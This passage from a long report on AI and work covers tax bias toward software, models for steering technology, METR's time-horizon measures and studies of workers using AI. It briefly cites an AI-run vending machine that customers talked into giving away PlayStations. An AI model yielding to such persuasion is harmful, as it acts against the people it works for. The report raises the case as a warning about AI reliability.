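| Training a company's own workers | 1.9% | 1.8% |

A negative rate is a subsidy. The service used a different method from the 2020 paper, so its figures don't continue the earlier series, but in both, the tax on software is far below the tax on labor. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner have since proposed ending the immediate deduction for data centers, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*.

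These cuts lower the cost of using a machine by a much smaller percentage than they lower the tax rate, because the tax applies only to the profit the machine earns beyond its wear and tear. A tax on labor, by contrast, applies to all of a worker's pay. Suppose $100 worth of software loses $23.40 of its value each year, the average rate in the 2020 paper, and its owners want $4 a year after tax. The software has to earn $28.41 a year at a tax rate of 20.2 percent and $27.47 at 1.8 percent, a difference of about 3 percent. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the act lowered the cost of using business capital by 2.3 percent overall and would raise investment by about 1.4 percent.

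The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank, illustrates the bias by comparing a company that buys a $500,000 machine and deducts it at once with a company that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years and deducts the wages over those ten years. This comparison exaggerates the deduction's bias, since both companies deduct their money when they spend it. The payroll and income taxes on the worker and the treatment of debt are stronger evidence. Because companies can also deduct interest, the act leaves a tax rate of −21.2 percent on equipment that a corporation buys entirely with borrowed money. Although the tax code favors machines over wages, it treats training about as generously as software (last row of the table), which limits the argument.

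Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital. Moving to these rates would raise employment by 4 percent, but the gain in welfare would equal only 0.38 percent of consumption. These results depend on how much more people save when they keep more of the return. The calculation assumes that a 1 percent increase in the share they keep raises the supply of capital by 0.65 percent. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick cited estimates 10 to 20 times as high. Robert Hall suggested that if savers responded without limit, the best tax on capital would be about 10 percent, roughly the rate in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that the evidence doesn't support an unlimited response, and Restrepo said that the employment gains held up when they assumed a larger response.

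Zwick's other objection seems more serious because it concerns what companies actually did. Those that bought more equipment to get faster deductions later spent more on wages, and studies of local areas found that employment stayed the same or rose. But one study found that such companies hired more skilled and fewer unskilled workers. So tax breaks for machines may help workers on average while hurting those whose tasks are easiest to automate. Some critics, including the libertarian Cato Institute (2026), deny that the tax code favors capital over labor. ITIF's *How MIT's Work of the Future Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) warns that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth.

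### What AI companies are used to selling

Past choices can make some inventions cheaper or more profitable than others, which economists call path dependence. The leading AI companies have experience in building automation software and selling it to large businesses. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that this inclines them to keep building it, and that they may see tools for workers as a threat to their main product. Start-ups often build on the big companies' platforms or hope to sell themselves to one, so they have reason to build automation software too. Tools that extend workers may also need years of investment, and workers may not want to learn a new way of doing their jobs.

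None of this has to be a market failure. A company that is good at one thing should usually keep doing it, and if customers wanted something else, competitors could supply it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson themselves expect some correction in the long run. A general AI model also leaves the design more open than a welding robot does, because customers can use the same model to assist workers or replace them.

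Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, uses patents from 66 countries to estimate path dependence, the degree to which past automation patents make further ones easier. He compares countries whose workforces were aging at different speeds, since a shortage of younger workers makes automation more profitable. An additional 1 percent of aging shifted patents toward automation by about 1.14 percent in the long run. Path dependence was modest, at 0.23 on a scale where 0 means none.

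Path dependence matters mainly because it magnifies other distortions. In Acemoglu's model, the best ratio of automation technology to other technology, divided by the market ratio, is (1 − t)^(s / (1 − d × s)).

- t is the harm to displaced workers that companies ignore, as a share of what automation produces. Acemoglu puts it at 0.07, based on how industrial robots affected employment and on studies in which people who lost their jobs lost about 15 percent of their earnings.
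- s is how easily producers can switch between the kinds of labor that the two technologies use. His estimate is 1.69.
- d is the strength of path dependence, 0.23.

The exponent is about 2.77, and 0.93^2.77 is about 0.82, so the best ratio is 18 percent below the market's. Without path dependence, it would be 12 percent below. If only half of the workforce earns rents, the gap shrinks to about 9 percent.

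### The goal of human-level AI

Researchers' ambitions also influence what they build. Brynjolfsson notes that copying a human ability makes a convenient research project, because people already show that the task is possible and useful. Acemoglu adds that researchers win prestige by matching human performance. Customers who expect AGI within a few years have little reason to pay for tools that help their staff, so that expectation can delay those tools even if it is wrong.

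A machine that matches a human ability doesn't always replace the human. The chatbot that helped couriers with impaired hearing in China works because computers learned to recognize and produce speech as people do. Broad ability is also useful in an assistant that has to answer whatever a mechanic or nurse asks. Fads are also hard to tell from good bets, which is why Acemoglu leaves this kind of distortion out of his estimates. General models have improved so much since he wrote in 2023 that the bet on them now looks better than it did. Public ownership might not change the goal much, since a government laboratory would probably hire from the same group of researchers.

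### What the market may get right

A company that ignores a more productive tool risks losing customers to one that uses it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson praise the early Ford Motor Company for creating a new product and many new occupations instead of cutting costs by a few percent. But Ford did this to make a profit.

Automation also benefits workers as consumers. Driving a car, managing investments and measuring blood sugar all used to take much more expertise, and automation made them cheap and easy for nearly everyone. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson agree that automation can raise wages even as labor's share of income falls. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* argues that critics who often cite self-checkout machines as automation that saves little overlook the useful things cashiers can do instead. How much that helps workers depends on whether the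 other jobs pay as much, and the evidence on rents suggests that many don't.

Another objection is that officials may choose worse than companies do. The economist Lawrence Katz, in a comment on the tax paper, imagined a government that taxes self-driving trucks because they replace drivers and save little money. The tax would hold back the trucks, which might later lead to new roads, cheaper transport and more local delivery jobs. He also cited a French study in which automation raised employment in industries that faced foreign competition, probably because it kept them in business. Zwick expected companies to relabel their machines to avoid such a tax, as some already relabel parts of buildings to get faster deductions. Even Brynjolfsson doubts that any official can predict which technologies will extend workers, and he prefers broad incentives.

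In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu thinks companies and scientists are better than governments at experimenting, and acknowledges that many government attempts to pick winners have failed. But he argues that prices can push the whole market in the same wrong direction, as when fuel prices leave out the damage from carbon emissions. A government could correct such an error by measuring the harm, without guessing which invention will succeed. The harm is easier to measure for carbon than for automation, because a ton of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, while the harm from a machine depends on what the replaced worker does next.

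Acemoglu estimates that the tilt toward automation costs the economy about 1 percent of consumption, or 0.2 percent if only half of workers earn rents. Similar calculations give losses of 2 to 3 percent for the tilt toward fossil fuels, and 5 to 6 percent of health care consumption for the tilt toward treating diseases instead of preventing them. He asks readers to treat all these numbers with "ample caution." The automation estimate relies on the same 15 percent earnings loss as the tax paper, so the two results aren't independent evidence. If AI takes over much more of people's work than robots did, the loss could be considerably larger than this estimate, which is based on older patents and can't account for such a change.

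## Whether the direction of AI can be steered, and for how long

Steering means using policy to change which technologies people develop. Many economists would rather let companies choose, then tax the winners to help the losers. They reason that if a machine raises total output, the gains are large enough to compensate everyone it hurts, so companies should build whatever is most productive. But governments may never pay the compensation, or may lose much of the money in collecting and distributing it. Steering could then be worthwhile even if companies made none of the mistakes that Acemoglu tries to measure.

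The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2026) work out when that is true in *Steering Technological Progress*, a paper they have revised several times since 2020.

### Two technologies and two planners

Imagine eight workers and two owners who can have one of two technologies.

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 110 |
| All eight workers | 60 | 44 |
| Both owners | 40 | 66 |
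| Each worker | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Each owner | 20 | 33 |

To compare them, a planner can average the logarithm of people's incomes, which counts a 10 percent raise as equally good for a poor person and a rich one. The average is 2.21 for A and 2.06 for B. These are as good as everyone earning 9.1 and 7.9, respectively. If the planner can choose only the technology, A is the better choice even though it produces less.

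Suppose the planner taxes the owners and pays the workers. Under B, the workers need 16 more to reach the 60 they would have under A, and the owners can give up 26 before they fall below their 40 under A. B can therefore leave everyone better off if more than 16 of those 26 reach the workers, which means losing less than about 38 percent in the transfer. Some money is lost because taxes discourage work and investment, and because running the program costs money. With a loss of 20 percent, the owners could pay 23 and the workers would receive 18.4, so both groups would be better off than under A. With a loss of half, the workers would have only 57 even if the owners paid the full 26.

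The model in the paper is more general. Each person owns some labor, some capital or both, and a technology setting, x, affects what each of them earns. The first planner can move money between people for free, so it can handle output and fairness separately. It chooses the x that maximizes output, then moves money until an extra dollar does as much good in one person's hands as in another's. Competing companies left alone would choose the same x, because it also maximizes their profit, but they would not redistribute income.

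The second planner can't move any money. Turning x up a little raises some people's earnings and lowers others', and the planner stops where the gains and losses cancel:

sum over everyone of m × (change in that person's earnings) = 0

Here m is the value the planner places on an extra dollar for that person, scaled so that the average is 1. It is usually above 1 for poor people and below 1 for rich people.

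Companies won't stop at that point by themselves, because output is still rising. A tax on x can stop them, and the model implies its size:

tax per step = sum over everyone of (1 − m) × (change in that person's earnings)

Suppose another step of automation adds 3 to the income of an owner whose m is 0.5 and takes 1 from a worker whose m is 1.5. The planner stops there, because the weighted gain and loss are both 1.5. Without a tax, a company would continue, because output would rise by 2. The formula sets the tax at (0.5 × 3) + (−0.5 × −1) = 2, exactly enough to make the company stop too. If a technology raises the earnings of people with a high m and lowers other people's earnings only slightly, the formula gives a subsidy instead of a tax.

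The formula's result depends heavily on who owns the capital. If the ten people in the example did the same job and owned equal shares of the capital, everyone's m would be 1, the tax would be zero, and B would give each of them 11. In purely financial terms, the better technology would then be whichever produces more. But real workers differ, and someone who loses a good wage to a machine may lose far more than they would gain from an equal share of its earnings.

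### What steering costs

Korinek and Stiglitz (2020), in the first draft of the paper, apply the model to automation. Machines do a share s of all tasks and people do the rest. With K units of machinery and L units of labor, output is (K/s)^s × (L/(1 − s))^(1 − s), and workers receive the share 1 − s of it. With 40 units of machinery and 60 of labor, output is highest when machines do 40 percent of the tasks:

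| Tasks that machines do | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 30% | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 91.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 79.8 | 71.8 | 8.0 |

The first step back from full efficiency lowers output by 2 percent and raises workers' income by 14 percent. Small steps reduce output only slightly because output is nearly flat around its peak. Later steps reduce it much more, and at 10 percent even the workers are worse off than at 20. The example also overstates the benefits of steering because it holds the stock of machines fixed. Owners whose income had dropped by more than a quarter would probably buy fewer machines, which would lower wages later.

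Another result in the draft is that making workers more productive may not be the way to raise their pay. Korinek and Stiglitz think the evidence favors the view that capital and labor are hard to substitute for each other. If so, doubling what each worker can do is like doubling the number of workers without adding machines, and wages fall relative to the return on capital. A planner who wants to raise wages should then improve the machines. They suspect that higher productivity had a similar effect in ride-sharing, where apps let drivers carry more passengers and the return on driving fell. Yet they also use navigation systems as an example of technology that is good for labor, whereas Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker.

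### When redistribution should take over

Real governments fall between the two planners because they can move money but waste some of it, a case that Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) add. If the government sets its taxes as well as it can, each person's m becomes one minus the waste from taxing that person another dollar. If that waste is 30 cents for an owner, an extra dollar of the owner's earnings counts as 70 cents. With no waste, every dollar counts the same and only total output matters. The more the government wastes, the stronger the case for steering. In the example of the ten people, a planner who maximizes average log income and taxes as well as possible under either technology should choose B if the loss is below 38 percent and A if it is above.

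*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches a more optimistic result by assuming that taxes don't change how much people work. In its model, AI helps some workers and can replace others, and those it can replace lose income even as the economy grows. A tax on the wages of the workers AI helps can then raise enough money to compensate the others and leave everyone better off.

The latest versions of *Steering Technological Progress* also cover what the government should do as AI makes human work less valuable. Steering becomes more useful at first, but beyond a critical point it becomes less useful and the best policy shifts toward redistribution.

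In a hypothetical example, a worker and an owner earn $100,000 a year between them, and the owner pays the worker $10,000 of it in support. Steering can raise the worker's wage by 10% at the owner's expense, and the gain is the rise in the sum of their log incomes.

- At a wage of $30,000, the gain is 0.021.
- At $15,000, it is 0.038.
- At $1,000, it is 0.008.

The gain grows at first because the worker gets poorer and needs the money more. It shrinks later because a tenth of a very low wage is very little money. At a wage of $1,000, taxing the owner another $2,000 produces a gain of about 0.105, even if a quarter of the money is lost before it reaches the worker.

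The threshold is a level of labor's value, with no set date. Korinek treats steering as a way to gain time before society reaches it. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, written for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he suggests preparing a "Seed Universal Income," a payment to everyone that would start small and grow automatically with income that doesn't come from work. He and Stiglitz also expect the purpose of steering to change. As pay matters less, governments should focus more on whether technology improves people's lives, including the meaning and company they find in their jobs, which markets price badly.

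Governments may not make the transfers that the theory calls for. Korinek and Stiglitz began with the worry that a country might not keep up large payments to people who no longer earn a living. Gioino (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job* that Stiglitz fears AI will worsen political as well as economic inequality. If so, workers would have to win generous transfers just when they had lost most of their bargaining power. That is a reason to build the institutions early, and perhaps also to continue steering for some time past the point where it ends in the simple model.

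### Buying, funding, taxing and bargaining

No government can observe x and tax it directly, and the tools governments do have are less precise. Korinek and Stiglitz admit that their formula would be hard to apply.

Acemoglu and colleagues start with health care and education, where the government already pays much of the bill. Public insurance programs paid 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and governments cover 92 percent of spending on schools. Public agencies could set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, and buy tools that meet them. Medicare and Medicaid could pay nurse practitioners for care they provide with AI's help. Agencies would need many more people who understand AI to do any of this, so the plan includes a federal office to advise them.

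Electronic health records show how much influence such a buyer has. About 10 percent of American hospitals used them when a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, and nearly all did within a decade. However, speeding up the adoption of a product, as that law did, is easier than choosing between a version that makes nurses' skills more valuable and one that makes them unnecessary. A public buyer with a tight budget may well prefer the second. Acemoglu and colleagues also worry that public money could protect bad ideas from competition. They suggest prize contests like those of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and point out that China gets strong companies by funding many rivals and letting most fail. They doubt American politics would tolerate so many publicly funded failures.

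The government can also steer AI at an earlier stage, through research grants. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is enough to make a difference, although industry hired almost 70 percent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. They would spend some of the money on studying how people and AI can work together well, since some pairings do better than either alone and others do worse. Korinek and Stiglitz want the government to consider a project's likely effects on workers before funding it.

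Some evidence favors grants over purchasing. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) uses patents and trade between US manufacturing industries to study what leads to new inventions. Growth in the available knowledge led to more innovation and larger markets, but growth in demand did not lead to more innovation. However, patents mostly capture radical inventions and provide little information about how companies use a technology. Purchasing may have more influence on use, which may be what determines whether an AI system assists a nurse or replaces one.

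Acemoglu and colleagues want companies to face the same tax rate on hiring and training people as on equipment and software, which are now taxed much less. This would end a bias toward replacing workers without creating one toward extending them, and officials wouldn't have to judge any particular tool. A hospital would pay the same higher tax on software whether it bought the software to assist its nurses or to replace them. Korinek and Stiglitz prefer to cut taxes on labor, or even subsidize it. That would avoid penalizing useful tools, but the government would have to find the money elsewhere.

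Workers can also bargain over how employers use AI. Korinek and Stiglitz expect unions and works councils, which represent employees inside a company, to be good judges of how a tool will affect their members. The best-known example is the contract that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023. A studio may give a writer an AI-generated draft to work from, but it must disclose that AI produced it. It also can't count the draft as source material, because that would reduce the writer's credit and pay. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require them to. AI could still speed up scriptwriting under these terms, but they change who gains from it.

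Other agreements and laws restrict the technology itself. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in February 2025 that keeps out fully automated terminals. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy, while allowing licensed therapists to use it for paperwork and other support. Such rules protect people who already have the job, but they may make shipping more expensive or leave some people without therapy. They also conflict with the looser licensing that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so most can't negotiate a contract like the dockworkers'.

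### How long people will be worth assisting

Most of these measures assume that a person with a good tool will keep doing better than the tool alone. Acemoglu and colleagues expect this because they think AGI is distant and AI makes too many mistakes to do most expert work alone. A stethoscope helps a doctor without being perfect, but a system that works alone has to be right nearly all the time. They cite as a warning an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations.

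The best-known measure of how much AI can do alone is the "time horizon" from the evaluation nonprofit METR. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 publicly available models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. They find that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 196 days, or 6.4 months, over the whole period it had measured. If the current pace lasted another year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to nearly seven working weeks.

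Two studies give reasons to be careful with these numbers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take them thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take. The speed of improvement is better established than the level, because the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation, while a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

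A bigger problem is that the horizon may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, benchmark scores imply that AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as those it completes in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Both companies know their models well and have strong reasons to use them, so poor tools or timid managers are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

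METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results fit how developers train the models, since training with automatic rewards works best when a computer can check the answer.

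A model that succeeds only half the time can still be useful without supervision if a program can easily check its answers. If the failures are independent, five attempts will produce at least one correct answer 97 percent of the time. So the argument from Acemoglu and colleagues is already weak for much software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It holds up better in hospitals and classrooms, where nobody can try five treatments or lessons on the same person and keep the one that worked. These are also the two places where Acemoglu and colleagues most want governments to act.

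The remaining gap could close faster than past trends suggest if AI speeds up its own improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of this to AI's help with the research. Readers can't check much of the basis for the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But research may well run into limits that more AI labor doesn't remove, such as the time and computing power that experiments take, which could keep the acceleration from compounding. Even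 so, a policy that needs decades to produce results, such as redirecting university research, now looks riskier than it did in February 2026.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models what happens to wages as machines take over tasks in order of difficulty. If there is always harder work for people to do and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. They can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment in machines and workers crowd into the remaining tasks. In this model, slowing automation can protect wages for a while even when full automation is certain.

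Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) distinguishes work that is essential to growth from work that isn't. As computing power expands, machines take over all the essential work, and people may keep some of the rest. A person's wage then approaches the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Wages might still be decent if that power were expensive, but labor's share of income would fall toward zero, and nearly all income would go to whoever owned the computers. Steering the design of AI could do little to change that. In a 2017 paper, Korinek and Stiglitz considered machines that come to dominate human labor and concluded that, under plausible conditions, taxes could still compensate those who lose.

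### The case against trying

Some people think full automation is coming whatever governments do. In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, argue that inventors tend to make the same discoveries independently once the groundwork exists, and that anyone who holds back will lose to competitors who don't. They welcome full automation because they think it would make the economy vastly richer and people could live on income other than wages. The economist Betsey Stevenson is much less interested in speeding up the shift to AI labor, but she also treats it as inevitable in the Ford School's *Stevenson* (2026) and calls for broad policy reform in response.

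Independent discovery is good evidence that a useful invention will eventually appear. It is weaker evidence about which inventions come first and how quickly employers adopt them, and steering mostly concerns order and timing. Patents shifted toward automation in countries where workers were aging, so inventors evidently respond to profit. A ten-year delay would be short in the history of technology, but it could cover the rest of a 55-year-old truck driver's career.

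Competition between countries is a stronger objection, especially for goods that cross borders. A country that taxed its automated factories might end up importing from automated factories abroad. Nursing, teaching and building repairs are harder to import, which is another reason to begin with services that the government already pays for.

Full automation, like technology B, can leave everyone better off only if enough of the money from a richer economy reaches people who no longer earn wages. The founders of Mechanize argue that it would, because many people already live on pensions, investments and government support. But current workers' wages pay for a large part of that support, and most households own little that would provide an income if their wages stopped.

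## What studies show about workers who use AI, and about exposed jobs

The case for steering rests partly on the hope that AI can make workers more productive without making them unnecessary. Researchers have tested this mainly with experiments that give some workers an AI tool and compare them with others who don't have it. These experiments can measure the tool's effect on output, but they rarely track pay and can't show how many people the employer will want a few years later. Economists look for those effects in payroll and tax records, which cover far more people but leave it uncertain how much of any change AI caused.

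### Novices and experts in customer support

The best-known workplace study is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. A large software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Among more than 5,000 agents, those with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by about 30 percent. The most experienced and skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

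The assistant had learned from the company's past chats, including those of its best agents, and it seems to have passed on their methods. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review that covers an early version of the study, reports that fewer agents quit and customers were happier.

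Acemoglu and colleagues would call this an expertise-leveling tool, but the study doesn't show how it affected wages. A newcomer who is good at the job after two months is more useful to the company but also easier to replace. The veterans' work trained the tool, but they own no part of it. The company may also need fewer people, because agents who resolve 15 percent more problems an hour can handle the same number of problems in 13 percent fewer hours. Cheaper support might lead a company to offer more of it, but lower costs don't cause customers to have more software problems.

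The weak result for experts has shown up elsewhere. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a customer service field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt how the best agents work. An expert who already knows the answer still has to read the AI's suggestion, or at least decide to ignore it.

The study of Chinese couriers with impaired hearing differs because the voice tool removed an obstacle to using skills the couriers already had, rather than copying what better couriers knew. That may be why they outperformed their hearing colleagues. But if customers order the same number of meals as before, some of the orders these couriers gained must have come from other couriers.

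### Experienced programmers

METR, whose time horizons measure what AI can do alone, also ran a trial in 2025 to test whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. The 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

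The study had only sixteen participants, and the data were consistent with a slowdown of anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. These programmers also knew their projects extremely well, so AI could add little to their knowledge, as with the best support agents. They thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. That error probably matters more now than the slowdown itself, because many figures on AI and productivity come from asking users.

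In February 2026, METR reported on a repeat of the experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 percent faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. METR thought both figures were probably too low, because 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those are likely to be the tasks where it helps most. METR decided to change the study's design. Other researchers will face the same problem, since randomized trials need people willing to work without the tool, and they become harder to find as the tool improves.

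*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by following the same employees over time as they adopt new AI tools. As they did so, the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. By August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. But nobody assigned the tools at random, and employees may adopt a tool just when they have more work to do. Lines of code are also a poor measure of value. Anthropic sells these tools and employs people who are unusually good at using them, so its results are better evidence of what is possible than of what a typical company should expect.

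### When a person and a machine do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatoq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI. A support agent can therefore do better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone.

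Two of the experiments show why. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent, because people overruled the AI when they shouldn't have. In the other, people identified birds from photographs. They were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Across all the experiments, combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI and could then tell when to trust it, and to hurt when the AI was better.

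Most of these experiments tested decisions, such as classifying an image. Few tested creating something, where combinations of people and AI did better. The experiments also predate current models, and many used systems that could only give a verdict. As models improve, adding a person makes the result worse on more tasks. By 2025, AI matched or beat industry professionals nearly half of the time on one benchmark of economically valuable tasks, according to a study that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen cite.

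Newer models have also changed what the person does. In the old experiments the person looked at one case and one suggestion, but an employee who runs several agents has to decide which of their work to check. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that even nontechnical employees would need half the work week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers began to value autonomy and judgment more than technical knowledge. Supervising agents might count as a new task in Acemoglu and colleagues' sense, since nobody did it a few years ago and few people are good at it yet. Whether it stays a human task depends on how long people can judge the work better than another AI could.

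### Whether skill grows or fades

In the customer-support study, agents who had used the AI assistant for a while still worked faster during its outages than they did before they had it. They had apparently learned something from it. Customer support is a favorable case for learning, though, because the agent reads every suggestion and sees how the customer reacts.

Other studies have found the opposite. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a task with an unfamiliar software library, half of them with AI. On a quiz right afterward, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, and the AI group was not significantly faster. Those who asked the AI to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues,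 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students in which the effect also depended on how the AI was used. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17 percent lower on an exam than those who practiced without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused almost no such harm.

Both studies concern beginners over a short period. Evidence about experts comes from four centers in Poland, where doctors used AI in some colonoscopies to help find growths that can turn into cancer. In the colonoscopies they did without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent after. This was not a randomized trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same months. If using AI caused the drop, a tool can help doctors while they use it and still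 make them worse at working without it.

Workers themselves mostly report learning more with AI. For the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its model Claude, Anthropic (2026) surveyed users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. Of these, 68 percent said they learned more with AI and 57 percent said it had made their skills more valuable. People who handed over more of their work reported learning at the same rate as everyone else. METR's results with programmers give reason to doubt such answers, and Anthropic acknowledges that the data don't rule out skills eroding. Longer use does improve people's ability to get good results from AI, according to The Decoder's account of an earlier edition.

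How a workplace uses the tool therefore seems to matter at least as much as the tool itself. A company can set up the same model to explain its reasoning or to deliver finished work. Delivering finished work is faster today, and the market failure that discourages companies from paying for training also gives them little reason to choose the model that explains.

### How little of the gain reaches pay

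In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked survey answers from about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to government records of pay and hours. The surveys, conducted in 2023 and 2024, covered eleven occupations where chatbots seemed especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Chatbot use was widespread, but they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

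Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time on average, far less than in most experiments. Experiments often use tasks that suit the tool, while a real job also includes meetings and time with patients or pupils. The economists estimated that only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gain had reached workers' pay. For someone who earns $50,000, a 3 percent gain in output would be worth $1,500 a year, and the worker would receive $45 to $105 of that.

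The study provides strong evidence on pay because it uses tax records, which don't depend on workers' memory or enthusiasm. It is a weaker guide to the present because its data end in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long pieces of work. Danish wages may also respond slowly, since unions negotiate them for much of the workforce. Nearly all the workers in the study already had jobs at the time, so it provides less evidence about people trying to get one.

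### Delegating and collaborating

Whether AI replaces or extends a worker depends partly on how people choose to use it. Anthropic's Economic Index records these choices, using Claude to sort samples of conversations by how much the user contributes. The March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) reports that collaborative use increased slightly. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the collaborative share of conversations on the Claude website rose from 52 percent in November 2025 to 53 percent in February 2026.

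This is much lower than the 78.7 percent in *The AI Skills Shift*, probably in large part because the definitions differ. The index counts a conversation as automated if the user asks for a finished product and then only requests changes, such as making an email more casual. Others might count that exchange as collaboration. Coding has also been moving from the website to tools that work more independently, The Decoder reports, so the share of collaborative conversations on the website can hold steady while people delegate more overall.

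The June 2026 edition doesn't give an overall split, but it shows that the product influences how much people delegate. A typical blog post written in Claude's chat interface or in Cowork, its tool for office tasks, took 13 rounds of back-and-forth between user and model. In Claude Code, which is built for programmers and can work for long periods alone, a typical session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. Many of these posts were similar. People delegated more in Claude Code even when the same model answered. So developers' choices about the interface, as well as the model's abilities, affect how far a tool replaces its user.

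In conversations about the tasks of well-paid occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn and users took 1.53 times as many turns as in conversations about tasks from the lowest-paid third. Anthropic interprets this extra work on both sides as closer to extending workers than displacing them. That is reasonable for the conversations it can see, but the index can't show whether a colleague used to do the part that Claude now does.

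In Anthropic's survey, people who delegated the most to AI were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The respondents were frequent users. Only 12 percent were women, and about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, which employ 4 percent of American workers. By contrast, in a broader 2024 survey that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, 42 percent of workers who used AI at work expected it to reduce their future job opportunities, compared with 30 percent of those who didn't. Only 10 percent of Anthropic's respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60 percent.

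### Young workers in exposed jobs

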